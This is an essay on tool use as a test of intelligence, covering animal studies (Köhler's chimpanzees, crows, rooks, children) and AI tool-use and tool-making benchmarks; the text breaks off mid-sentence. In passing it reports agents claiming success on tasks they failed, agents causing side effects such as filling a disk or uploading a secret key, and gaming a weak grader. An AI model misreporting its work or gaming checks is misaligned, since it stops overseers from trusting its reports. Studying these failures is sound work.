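During the First World War, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler observed captive chimpanzees making tools. His best-known animal, Sultan, had two hollow sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside the cage. After failing for a long time, Sultan gave up and played with the sticks. As he played, he fitted one into the other and immediately used the longer stick to pull in the banana.

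Fragaszy and Mangalam point out that Köhler himself recorded a messier process than the sudden insight textbooks often describe in his experiments. When he hung a banana out of reach, a chimpanzee named Sultan first jumped for it and moved a box around the room aimlessly before he put it under the fruit and climbed up. Two days later, in a room with a higher ceiling, Sultan had two boxes and two sticks. He carried the boxes all over the cage but never stacked them under the banana. None of the other chimpanzees stacked boxes efficiently either.

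#### Crows and rooks

Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, is the most famous toolmaker among birds. Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik described her toolmaking in *Science* in 2002. They had given Betty and a male crow a straight wire and a hooked one, to see which the birds would use to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When the male took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. The researchers repeated the test with only straight wire, and she made a hook in nine of ten trials.

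Wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs, and in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that they also bend their tools. When Betty made her hook, she may therefore have been applying a habit of her species to a new material, rather than imagining a hook and then making one. That would still show useful flexibility, but it makes her hook weaker evidence of invention than it first seemed.

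Rooks make a better test because they don't usually use tools in the wild, and they can't have inherited a habit of making hooks if their species has none. In 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that captive rooks also bent straight wire into hooks and used them to lift a bucket. The rooks knew the shape they needed because they had used ready-made hooks before, but nobody had shown them how to make one.

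Researchers are still finding new cases of tool use, including in cattle, where few people had thought to look. In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg described Veronika, a pet cow in Austria that scratches herself with a deck brush held in her mouth. She tends to use the bristles on her back and the smooth handle on the softer skin of her underside. This is tool use rather than tool making, but she chooses between the brush's two ends, which Povinelli's chimpanzees failed to do with their rod.

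### Children who can use a hook but not invent one

Betty's task is hard for young children. In *Making Tools Isn't Child's Play* (2011), Sarah Beck, Ian Apperly and colleagues put a small bucket at the bottom of a tall tube and gave children a straight pipe cleaner, which bends easily. Almost none of the three- to five-year-olds made a hook. Eight-year-olds did about as well as adults.

The younger children seem to have lacked the idea of making a hook when there wasn't one in front of them. They had the skill, since even the three-year-olds could usually bend a hook after watching an adult do it. They also knew what a hook was for. Four-year-olds who could choose between a hooked tool and a straight one chose the hook. Letting children handle the materials beforehand did not help.

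*LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026), an experiment on whether language models build tools without being told to, cites Neldner and colleagues (2020) for the same gap. The paper says that children can't invent a tool until years after they can reliably use an equivalent one that someone has demonstrated.

Small children can, however, work out some uses of a tool on their own. Scientific American's *Toddlers Instinctually Know How to Use a Wild Ape's Tools* describes a three-year-old who, without instructions, picks up a Velcro-covered rod to pull three sponges out of a box through a small hole. Somebody had already made the right tool and left it nearby, whereas in the pipe cleaner task the child also has to think of the tool.

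### Knowing what a tool is for and being able to use it

Tool use also involves separate abilities, and some brain injuries damage one but not another. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues cite a study by Georg Goldenberg and Josef Spatt (2009) as evidence that patients can lose the ability to use a tool while still understanding its purpose. A person with this kind of damage might say that a hammer is for driving in nails but hold it by the wrong end.

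Semantic dementia gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words and objects mean. John Hodges and colleagues found in 2000 that patients with this disease often could not use familiar objects correctly, but could still choose and use an unfamiliar tool to solve a mechanical puzzle. They could work out what the tool would do from its shape.

In *Looking for intoolligence*, Heinke and Osiurak (2017) draw on studies of patients with brain injuries and treat making a tool and using it as two independent mental steps. Injuries in adults can't show how these abilities develop, because the patients had all of them before they were injured. But they do show that a person who does well at one task with a tool may lack the other abilities. A machine could also have some of these abilities without the others, possibly in combinations that no human brain injury would produce.

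### From tools to general intelligence

The wasp shows that an animal can use a tool without general intelligence. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use*, Volter and Call (2014) hold that using a tool does not in itself require sophisticated thinking. Requiring the animal to make the tool is a stricter criterion.

Betty the crow made a hook, which most five-year-olds can't do, but a five-year-old has broader abilities. The child can hold a conversation, follow a story and learn the rules of a new game. Betty's hook shows impressive skill at one kind of problem. Most animals that use tools do so to get food, so even a very good toolmaker may have a narrow range of abilities.

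A lack of tool use is also weak evidence of a lack of intelligence. Watching rooks only in the wild would not have revealed what they can do with a piece of wire. An animal may not need tools because its beak already does the job, or its body may be unable to hold them. The chimpanzees that solved the trap problem only with their fingers had learned how to keep food out of the trap, but they would have failed a test of tool use.

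Making a wide range of new tools for unfamiliar problems would be much better evidence of intelligence than making any single tool. It comes close to Bergson's idea of varying tools without limit, and it is hard to explain as a fixed routine or a habit. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* proposes a "tooling test" for machines, with several increasingly difficult stages, so that the result is a degree of intelligence. But even a brilliant toolmaker might be unable to do much else, so a judge would still have to look at other abilities.

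#### Whether people moved the line

Crain and colleagues begin their paper with an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless animal with two feet. Diogenes brings in a plucked chicken, and Plato then adds broad, flat nails to the definition.

The tool criterion seems to have changed in a similar way. Tool making became the mark of humanity after people learned that animals use tools. When chimpanzees were found to make tools too, some writers asked for tools that make other tools. The real aim may have been to exclude animals.

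The order of events only partly supports that account. Franklin chose tool making in the eighteenth century and Bergson asked for tools to make tools in 1907, both long before Goodall saw a chimpanzee strip a twig. Animal tool use was also known well before the 1960s. *Tool Use* notes that naturalists documented it well in the nineteenth century, and Povinelli and Henley (2020) say that people have known or strongly suspected for about two thousand years that other species make and use tools. Some people went on calling tools uniquely human long after there was good evidence against it.

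It can be reasonable to change a criterion after a counterexample. Adding "with flat nails" to the definition of a human as a "featherless biped" excludes a plucked chicken, but flat nails have nothing to do with any interesting difference between people and other animals. Requiring many kinds of tool is a better amendment, because tools mattered in the first place as something people can adapt to almost any purpose. If someone adds a condition after a machine has met the old one, it is reasonable to ask whether they could have defended the new condition before the machine passed.

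## Testing whether a machine can use tools

By the 1990s, the AI programs that worked best were each limited to one area of expertise. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, expected the field to return to its original aim of building programs with general ability. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he predicted that these programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. They would have to find out "what knowledge and tools are available to match the problems they face" and learn how to use them.

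This is close to how AI products now work. A language model that is unreliable at long multiplication can pass the problem to a calculator program. But Nilsson wanted a general program to find a suitable tool itself, and to learn to use it if it was new. A model doesn't meet that standard if a programmer has arranged for every calculation to go to the same calculator, because the programmer chose the tool.

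### The tooling test

Ten years later, Robert St. Amant and Alexander Wood proposed a test of this ability, the "tooling test", in *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents*. It uses physical tools because they thought that skill with these could lead to skill with tools for thinking. An animal, person or robot has to reach a goal, such as getting hold of an object, by using the right tool to overcome an obstacle.

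The judge has to make three assumptions about the subject. The first is what it can physically do, because failing to swing a forty-pound sledgehammer doesn't mean a small child lacks intelligence. The second is what it might want, such as food or, for a robot, a chance to recharge. The third is that it will cooperate, because the judge can't learn anything about its intelligence if it refuses to move.

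The test then has four stages, and passing each one is evidence of greater intelligence than the one before.

1. **Simple tool use.** The subject pokes an object out of a gap with a pole, or lifts a heavy lid with a lever. It can see how the tool works.
2. **Tool construction.** The subject has to alter a tool or build one. If a wrench is too short to turn a bolt, for example, it might slide a length of pipe over the handle.
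3. **Tools with hidden workings.** The subject picks a lock, or works the levers of a machine inside a closed case. It has to explore and infer what is happening out of sight. If that would take too long, a helper demonstrates the solution, and the judge checks whether the subject can then solve similar problems. The judge can also make the tool unreliable, to see whether the subject still learns when the right action sometimes fails.
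4. **Collaboration.** The helper struggles with a job that needs two, such as lifting a large lid. The subject has to work out what the helper wants and join in. This is harder when the goal is one that the subject would not normally have.

St. Amant and Wood claim that their test has several advantages over Turing's. Each trial has a clear result because the subject either reaches the goal or doesn't, so there is no need to decide how long a conversation should last. The overall result is a degree of intelligence rather than a pass or fail. The subject also doesn't need to pass for a person, and a solution no human would think of counts just as much.

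They also say the tasks are independent of culture, whereas someone might fail Turing's test by not knowing the news. This is only partly true, because bolts and locks come from particular cultures too, and a person who had never seen a screw thread would be at a disadvantage.

One argument that skill with tools is good evidence of wider ability uses the example of aliens who land on Earth in a working spaceship. We would think the aliens intelligent even if we couldn't talk to them. That seems right, but building a spaceship takes a vast range of tools and a great deal of science. The example therefore supports the hardest versions of the test much better than it supports simple ones, such as poking something with a pole.

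One objection is that the tooling test, like Turing's, judges only behaviour. St. Amant and Wood reply that researchers also judge animals by what they do, and no longer dismiss a chimpanzee's intelligence as mere imitation. The reply is fair, but those researchers don't treat success alone as proof of intelligence. They turned the food tube's trap upside down because a successful monkey might have learned only a habit. Researchers testing language models have another reason for caution, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the test.

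The paper also suggests replacing the subject with a robot that a person operates by remote control, and asking an observer whether the robot is acting by itself. The same setup would provide a useful human baseline. The person would have to use the robot's grippers and cameras, so any difference between the person's results and the machine's would reflect their decisions more than their bodies.

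### How a language model uses a tool

Most of a language model's tools are programs. Suppose an airline uses a model to answer customers, and a passenger wants a direct flight from Boston to Chicago on 4 March. A tool call would go roughly as follows.

1. Before the conversation starts, the harness gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the details that the tool needs, which programmers call arguments. A tool named `search_direct_flight` might need two cities and a date.
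2. The model reads the passenger's message and writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of the tool and the arguments "Boston", "Chicago" and "4 March".
3. The harness recognises the format and runs the search. The model itself only writes text and never touches the airline's database.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's input. This might be a list of flights, or an error message because the date was in the wrong form.
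5. The model reads the result and either replies to the passenger or makes another call, perhaps to book a seat.

The model might guess at a flight instead of searching, choose the wrong tool, mix up the two cities or misread the result. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark that checks calls one by one. A response counts as correct if the task needed no tool and the model called none, or if the model chose all the right tools with the right arguments.

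They also describe a "Tool Dexterity Index", in which a model earns 1 point each time it makes the best use of a tool, loses 1 each time it misuses one and loses 0.5 each time it ignores a better one. The score is the total divided by the number of opportunities. If a model has ten opportunities and makes the best use of a tool seven times, misuses one once and ignores a better one twice, it scores (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5.

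Scoring each tool call makes it easy to see where a model went wrong, but it can penalise a model for using different steps to reach the right result. Many newer benchmarks therefore check only the final result, such as whether a passenger has the right seat.

### What the benchmarks ask for

GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of questions that are tedious to research but have short answers. One is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients in early 2018, according to a US government website. The system has to find the right page and read off the number. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools managed 15%, a score that is now largely out of date.

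tau2-Bench is about customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second language model plays the customer. A typical customer wants to change a flight, and the agent has to ask for the details, check them against the airline's policy and update the booking. In the phone company's tasks, the customer has tools too. If a phone has lost its connection, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing the settings.

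In both benchmarks, the agent knows from the start which tools it has. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) makes finding them part of the task. Shepard and Salimans, who work at Zapier, a company that connects business software, simulate 47 applications with about 500 operations in total. The agent gets only two tools, one that searches the documentation and returns the five best matches, and one that carries out an operation.

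In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary in the right chat channel. The calendar event takes priority because a senior executive is attending. An outside partner has emailed to insist that the Zoom meeting is critical, but the rules require the agent to ignore such requests. Another event's description gives the same time as the clash, although the event takes place hours later. The grader checks that five things are present at the end, such as the correct new title, and that six are absent, such as a change to the wrong meeting.

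*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 longer jobs on a desktop computer. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim on an old-fashioned website. It reads a guide to the process, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and gets the employee's details from an earlier claim. An email that arrives while it is working changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency, which the agent should notice and ask the user about.

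### Scores and reasons for failure

Scores on these harder benchmarks have risen quickly. In April 2026, the best model on AutomationBench, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 41.4%, according to a result from OpenAI listed in AGI Society's comparison.

On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June, fully completing 20.6% of the jobs and scoring 54.8% with partial credit for partly finished ones. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per job, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is a clear improvement on Opus's, by 17.8 points if the partial-credit score is the right comparison and by 52 points if the full-completion rate is.

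The models in the earlier tests could operate the software. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 1.5% on AutomationBench, completed 97% of a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. The difficulty was in deciding what to do, and giving models the right tools apparently helped much less than giving them hints. When Shepard and Salimans gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the tools each task needed, in a simpler form, its score rose from 9.6% to 14.3%. Small models could score around 80–100% with a hint sheet that listed which operations to call and gave clues about the details.

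Agents on both benchmarks also tended not to check their work. On AutomationBench, a model might process most of twelve emails and then report that it had finished. Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of its failures, and Gemini in 91%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents forgot instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

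GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on longer jobs. They completed 20–24% of the jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

Some agents also used a tool effectively without considering its side effects. One noticed that a computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job, which filled the disk. Another uploaded a software project along with a file containing a secret access key. A judge who checks only whether the job was finished would miss both mistakes.

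### Familiar tools in unfamiliar combinations

A high score may show only that a model can handle the combinations of tools that a benchmark includes. People who write benchmarks usually start with a story, such as a passenger who wants to cancel a trip, and then work out which tools the task requires, so the same few sequences of tools tend to recur.

In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) reversed this process to make new tasks for tau2-Bench. They trained a simple program to generate plausible sequences of tools. An implausible sequence might, for example, change a reservation after cancelling it. They selected a varied set from 2,000 candidates for each type of business and had a language model write a task around each selected sequence. Another model then made the tasks harder by making customers vaguer and less cooperative and by adding decoys, such as a fully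 booked flight on the right route.

The table shows how often three of the models succeeded on a single try, before and after the change. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer in every case.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |

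Gemini 3 Flash scored close to perfect on two of the three original sets but lost a large part of its score on the new tasks. It was also inconsistent. It solved 34% of the new airline tasks on a single try, but only 22% on all three of three tries. An airline would care about the second figure because it can't expect passengers to repeat a request when the model fails.

The new sequences are probably not the main reason for the fall, however. Keren and colleagues tested two models on airline and shop tasks before and after making the tasks harder with difficult customers and decoys. That step alone cut success rates by 36–55%. Gemini 3 Flash's total fall on the same two sets was 53% and 50%, so the step may account for most of it. Either way, the original scores overstated how well the models could handle ordinary customer service, where some customers are vague or wrong.

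Models also did 43% worse on tasks with more tools that change something, such as a booking, than on tasks with more tools that only look something up. Cancelling the wrong ticket creates a new problem to fix, while a failed search can be repeated. The models in this study are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the size of these drops may not apply to current systems.

### Controlling a robot

The tooling test is about physical objects, while the benchmarks so far are all about software. AA-Robotics, an early version of a benchmark, comes closer to a physical test by measuring whether language models can make sense of physical situations, plan what to do and carry it out. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a score of 79, followed by the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 75, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests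 AI models. The firm is already adding harder tasks.

Whether controlling a robot is tool use depends on whether the robot counts as part of the system being tested. If the robot is the model's body, walking across a room is not tool use, and tool use begins when the robot picks something up. But if the robot is outside the system, every step it takes is tool use. For a comparison with people, it makes more sense to treat the robot as a body, because moving your own arm doesn't count as using a tool.

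### How much of the tooling test the benchmarks cover

The software benchmarks cover the first stage of the tooling test well and the other three only in part.

| Stage | What current benchmarks include | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple use | All four require an agent to operate software that someone has supplied | Physical tools |
| Construction | Agents can write their own scripts on OSWorld 2.0 | Scores depend on the finished job, not on whether the agent built a tool |
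| Hidden workings | AutomationBench agents have to search for suitable operations, and 22 OSWorld 2.0 jobs involve following a tutorial | The software comes with instructions, so agents have less need to learn by experiment |
| Collaboration | tau2-Bench customers sometimes use tools alongside the agent, and six OSWorld 2.0 jobs require it to consult the user | Someone tells the agent what they want, so it doesn't have to infer the goal by watching |

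The benchmarks also involve longer and more complicated tasks than St. Amant and Wood planned for. Their tasks involve one obstacle and a few objects, while a task in OSWorld 2.0 may take an agent hundreds of actions and require information scattered across several applications. Forgetting one instruction can spoil the result. A robot that passes all four stages of the tooling test might therefore still be unable to do office tasks such as submitting an expense claim.

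### The four questions applied to tool use

A system can use a tool without having general intelligence. A travel website follows fixed rules, yet it sends an airline's database much the same request as a language model does. A single correct tool call is therefore almost no evidence of general intelligence. Success on hundreds of varied tasks is better evidence, because no simple set of rules would cover them. But nearly all of these tasks are office work or research at a computer, and a system could be excellent at them while having little ability at anything else.

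A system can also pass a badly designed test without doing the task. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can get full marks for a driving route.

A generally intelligent person could easily fail these tests. Few people know how to write a request to a web service, so most would do badly on AutomationBench at first. A brilliant engineer from 1900 would fail every job on OSWorld 2.0. AutomationBench also gives no credit for a task with one missing detail, on the grounds that businesses don't want half-finished work. That rule is sensible for a buyer, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much a system understood.

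The main strength of tool use as a criterion is that it can be measured consistently. A program can check whether a machine gave a meeting the right title, and two judges will get the same answer. But the judges still have to agree on what to count. In the same runs on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% without credit for partial work and 54.8% with it. Each task cost about $72, so a judge with a smaller budget might have limited the number of steps and reported a lower score.

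A pass is harder to interpret once developers train for the test. The best reported score on AutomationBench more than quadrupled in five months, which may reflect better general reasoning, more practice at this kind of work, or both. Shepard and Salimans keep at least half of their tasks private so that models can't memorise the answers, but developers can still train models on thousands of similar office tasks.

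To test whether a system meets Nilsson's requirement, a judge could build an application that no model has seen, write an incomplete manual for it, and give the system twenty jobs that need it. The system could keep notes between jobs. If it worked much faster and made fewer mistakes by the twentieth job, it would have learned to use the tool. AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0 score each task separately, so a system that learns this way gets no more credit than one that works everything out again each time.

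## Testing whether a machine makes its own tools

Most software benchmarks score only the finished job, so an agent that writes a clever script along the way gets no more credit than one that clicks through every step. Some researchers think the script is what matters, because a machine that makes its own tools doesn't depend on the ones it was given and can take on jobs its designers never thought of.

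### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and people would soon fall far behind.

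This makes machine design special among abilities, because it can improve all the others. A machine that surpasses people at everything can design machines, but being able to design machines doesn't imply being able to do everything else.

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised programs could produce better and better AI even if none of them had general intelligence. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips. No task requires competence at everything, so the programs could divide the work.

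Drexler still defines general intelligence by what a system can create. He calls anything an AI system does for someone a service, and thinks a system is generally intelligent if it has an open-ended ability to develop new services. Suppose a museum wants to identify thousands of beetles and no program for this exists. A generally intelligent system would discuss the job with the curators, collect photographs, train a program to recognise the species, and test it. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler's slides for a workshop in January 2019, summarises the definition as "Automated service development is general intelligence". Many cooperating programs might develop these services, so a judge would have to test them all together.

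One problem with this definition is that new services can all be of the same kind. Existing software can train an image classifier on any set of labelled photographs. It could supply the beetle program, then one for mushrooms and one for damaged roofs, but it can't do anything else. Drexler's word "open-ended" presumably excludes this software, but then someone has to decide how varied the services must be.

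*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by someone who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, gives reasons to doubt that specialised services can divide the work so neatly. Many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. Writing the post, for example, meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way, and it is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Something also has to combine the services for each new job, which seems to require a broad understanding of the world. If so, the system's generality comes from this understanding, and making tools is only one of the things it makes possible.

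### The missing screwdriver

In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) consider much simpler inventions. They named their test after a 1980s television hero who escapes from danger using paper clips and rubber bands.

In one of their examples, a robot has to fasten two blocks together by tightening a screw that is already in place. Its toolbox should contain a screwdriver, pliers and a hammer, and a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape are nearby. But the screwdriver is missing, and the robot knows no other way to turn a screw.

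But the edge of the coin would fit the slot. To discover this, the robot has to question its assumption that only a screwdriver turns screws, and then try other objects. If the screw is at the bottom of a deep hole, the robot also has to make a tool by gripping the coin with the pliers, and perhaps taping the two together.

Sarathy and Scheutz distinguish between an agent's world, which is everything an agent of its type could perceive and do, and the part of that world it currently knows about. In a MacGyver problem, the agent can reach the goal in its world, but not using only the part it currently knows about. It first has to learn something by observing, experimenting or taking advice, and then it only needs to make an ordinary plan.

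#### Why nobody can check for MacGyver problems in practice

In a MacGyver problem, the agent cannot reach the goal with what it knows, but could if it knew everything about its world. A computer has to check both conditions to decide whether a problem is of this kind.

Sarathy and Scheutz assume that the number of possible situations is finite, so a computer can, in principle, always find the answers. It can list every situation the agent could reach, first using only the actions the agent knows and then using every action possible in the agent's world, and check whether the goal is on each list.

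In practice, the lists are far too long. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a situation, such as whether the screw is tight, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. With 300 facts, there are more possible situations than atoms in the observable universe, and a full description of a workshop would need many more facts. Sarathy and Scheutz show that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. Shortcuts may work in particular cases, but no method avoids this growth in all of them.

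An agent that is stuck therefore usually can't tell whether it has missed a solution or none exists. A judge can avoid this problem by building a small artificial world and hiding a solution in it.

The judge also has to know what the agent hasn't already learned, which is difficult with a language model. Using a coin as a screwdriver is a common household trick, and a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it. If so, the missing screwdriver is not a MacGyver problem for that model.

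Sarathy and Scheutz leave open how to score an agent's resourcefulness. They define a problem's difficulty as the length of the shortest computer program that could list the best ways of gaining the missing insight, but no general method can calculate this length. Their work is more useful for designing tests than as a test.

### Finding a new use for an old object

The robot has to notice both that the coin might help and that its edge, not its face, fits the slot. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, test language models on both steps with about 14,000 household problems. They used GPT-5.2 to catalogue almost 4,000 objects and their 26,000 parts, with each part's properties and possible uses. They then picked uses from the catalogue and had GPT-5.2 write a problem around each one. For example, someone who has to open a sealed box without a knife could use the tip of a key,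 because it is hard and sharp. The model being tested reads the problem and a description of the available objects, and has to name the right object, the right part and how to use it.

The ten models that Qian and colleagues tested chose the right object 51% of the time on average, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. Qwen3-32B did best at choosing both, with 26%, while GPT-5.2 scored 18%. Larger models had only a limited advantage. Among the Qwen3 models, the score for choosing both rose from 19% with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 25% with 14 billion, but only to 26% with 32 billion. All the models did worse on rare uses than on common ones.

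In another version of the test, the models had to ask for each object's description separately. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14% to 8%, and Qwen3-32B's from 25% to 7%. The models tended to settle on an early guess. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object, it had asked for the right one's description in only 8% of cases.

The 19% may be too low, because Qian and colleagues accept only one object and part for each problem. A language model checked that no other choice was better, but people might disagree with it. A second language model compared the official answers with the tested models' answers that were marked wrong, and it chose the official answer more than 95% of the time. But it was also given a written justification of the official answer, which may have influenced its choice.

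The test also leaves out the part of the robot's task that requires discovering things by experiment. The descriptions list the properties of every part, so the model only has to draw the right conclusion from them.

### Making a tool on request

The simplest way to test tool making is to ask the machine to make a tool. Several systems from 2023 established the idea. LATM ("large language models as tool makers") separated making a tool from using it, and CREATOR separated making a tool from deciding how to use it. Voyager used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by setting its own goals, writing code to achieve them, and saving working code in a library for reuse. But as Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues point out, GPT-4's training had already given it basic facts about Minecraft that a new human player would have to find out, such as that zombies drop rotten flesh.

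In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask models to make whole sets of tools. They collected 86 servers, which are programs that offer tools to a language model in a standard format. Together the servers have 508 tools, for purposes ranging from weather forecasts to travel. One server, for example, can search for holiday rentals and look up the details of a listing. The model under test gets only a general description of what someone needs. It has to decide which tools to make and what information each one requires, then write the code.

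Xia and colleagues check the result at four levels:

1. Does the server start, and does it list its tools in the right format?
2. Do the tools have similar names and inputs to the originals?
3. Do they give the right outputs? There are 9,441 unit tests, which are small checks with a known correct answer. The strict version includes unusual and invalid inputs.
4. Are they useful? Another model, Qwen3-14B, uses the tools on a set of 2,150 tasks. It is the same model every time, so differences in the results should come from the tools.

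The model either writes everything in one pass or works in a repair loop, where it has up to ten steps to run its code, see what went wrong and fix it. The table shows the results for one pass first, then those for the repair loop.

| Model | Server starts | Strict unit tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% → 94% | 16% → 25% | 37% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% → 98% | 4% → 26% | 10% → 58% |
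| Qwen3-235B | 33% → 97% | 11% → 21% | 29% → 47% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1% → 96% | 0% → 18% | 1% → 47% |

GPT-5.1 did far better than the other models in a single pass, mainly because most of their servers didn't start. With the repair loop, Gemini did almost as well as GPT-5.1. Allowing repairs is also the fairer test, since few programmers would hand over code they had never run. Even with repairs, all the models did badly on the strict unit tests. Their tools were apparently good enough for many ordinary tasks but unreliable with unusual inputs, such as a check-out date before the check-in date. Newer models would probably do better.

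Xia and colleagues define some of these percentages inconsistently. Their main text describes the unit test score as the share of tools that pass, but their appendix calculates it as how closely each output resembles the correct one. The task success score is meant to compare the new tools with the originals, but under the appendix's formula, a task scores zero whenever Qwen3-14B does it perfectly with the original tools, however good the new ones are. The large gains from the repair loop are probably real, but a contract requiring "60% on Tool-Genesis" would need to define what that means.

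### Agents that rewrite their own software

Some agents improve the software they run on. The idea goes back to 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would improve its expected results. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so recent agents make a change, test the new version on a benchmark and keep it if it does well.

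The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of many different versions of itself and explores several lines of development at once. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to change next by rating each one on the performance of all its descendants, because the version with the best score now may not lead to the best ones later. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

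*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and makes controlled comparisons between versions to find out which changes help, much as Gregor Mendel did with pea plants. Earlier agents usually changed their code after looking at one failed attempt at one task. The new agent rewrote only the harness around its language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which stayed the same. Its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, higher than GPT-5's.

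The new harness also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% with it. The agent had therefore made something another system could use, although how much the harness helped depends on DeepSeek's score without it.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself, and reports gains in more than one field. Editing that procedure is close to what Bergson meant by making tools for making tools.

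These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence of general intelligence. An agent that has become much better at programming exercises may be no better at planning a wedding. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) makes the similar point that gains on a benchmark don't establish generality or improvement on other kinds of task. People also gave these agents the goal of improving and a way to measure their progress, so the agents didn't have to realise that a better tool would be useful.

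### Choosing to make a tool

An office worker who builds a spreadsheet when the boss asks for one has a useful skill. A colleague who notices that everyone keeps retyping the same figures and builds a spreadsheet unasked also shows initiative. Young children have a similar gap, since they can bend a hook after a demonstration years before they would think of it themselves.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues measure this second ability with a game called Lomekwi, named after a site in Kenya where archaeologists found very early stone tools. A model is in a vault and has to open every door within a limited number of actions. Examining a door takes one action and produces one of several types of shard, along with a key to a random door. The model may already have that key. Combining two objects or using an object on a door also takes one action, but picking things up takes none.

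The model can win by examining doors until it has every key. It can also combine one particular pair of shards into a machine that makes the right key for any door the model uses it on. The model is told that it can combine objects, but not that there is a machine to build.

The objects are named with random single letters so that the model can't rely on memories of other games. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues also tried other kinds of name. With invented words such as "mifkand", Claude Opus won 24 of 40 games, but it sometimes made up a fantasy story, including a "wardbane" that didn't exist. It won 26 games with single letters and none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", where it lost track of its objects.

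#### Separating the steps

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues divide a model's performance into four probabilities:

- **Curiosity (C)** is the probability that the model at some point holds both of the shards it needs.
- **Recognition (R)** is the probability that it builds the machine, if it has held both shards.
- **Efficiency (E)** is the probability that it wins, if it has built the machine.
- **Grind (G)** is the probability that it wins without building the machine.

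A model can win either with the machine or without it, so its overall probability of success, S, is the sum of the probabilities of these two outcomes. The probability of winning without the machine is G. To win with the machine, the model has to get the shards, then build the machine, then open all the doors. The probability of getting the shards is C, the probability of then building the machine is R, and the probability of then winning is E, so the probability of all three is C × R × E. This gives

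S = CRE + G.

Suppose one model has C = 0.9, R = 0.5, E = 0.8 and G = 0.3. Its probability of success is 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66. Another has C = 0.95, R = 0.2, E = 0.9 and G = 0.6, so its probability of success is about 0.17 + 0.6 = 0.77. The second model wins more often, but it builds the machine in only 19% of games, compared with 45% for the first. A benchmark that reported only wins would not show this difference.

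#### The budget for ten doors

The number of actions has to be large enough that a model can win without the machine, but small enough that this is risky. With ten doors, the first key is always new. Once the model has nine keys, each examination has only a one in ten chance of producing the last one, so finding it takes ten examinations on average. Adding up the averages for all ten keys gives

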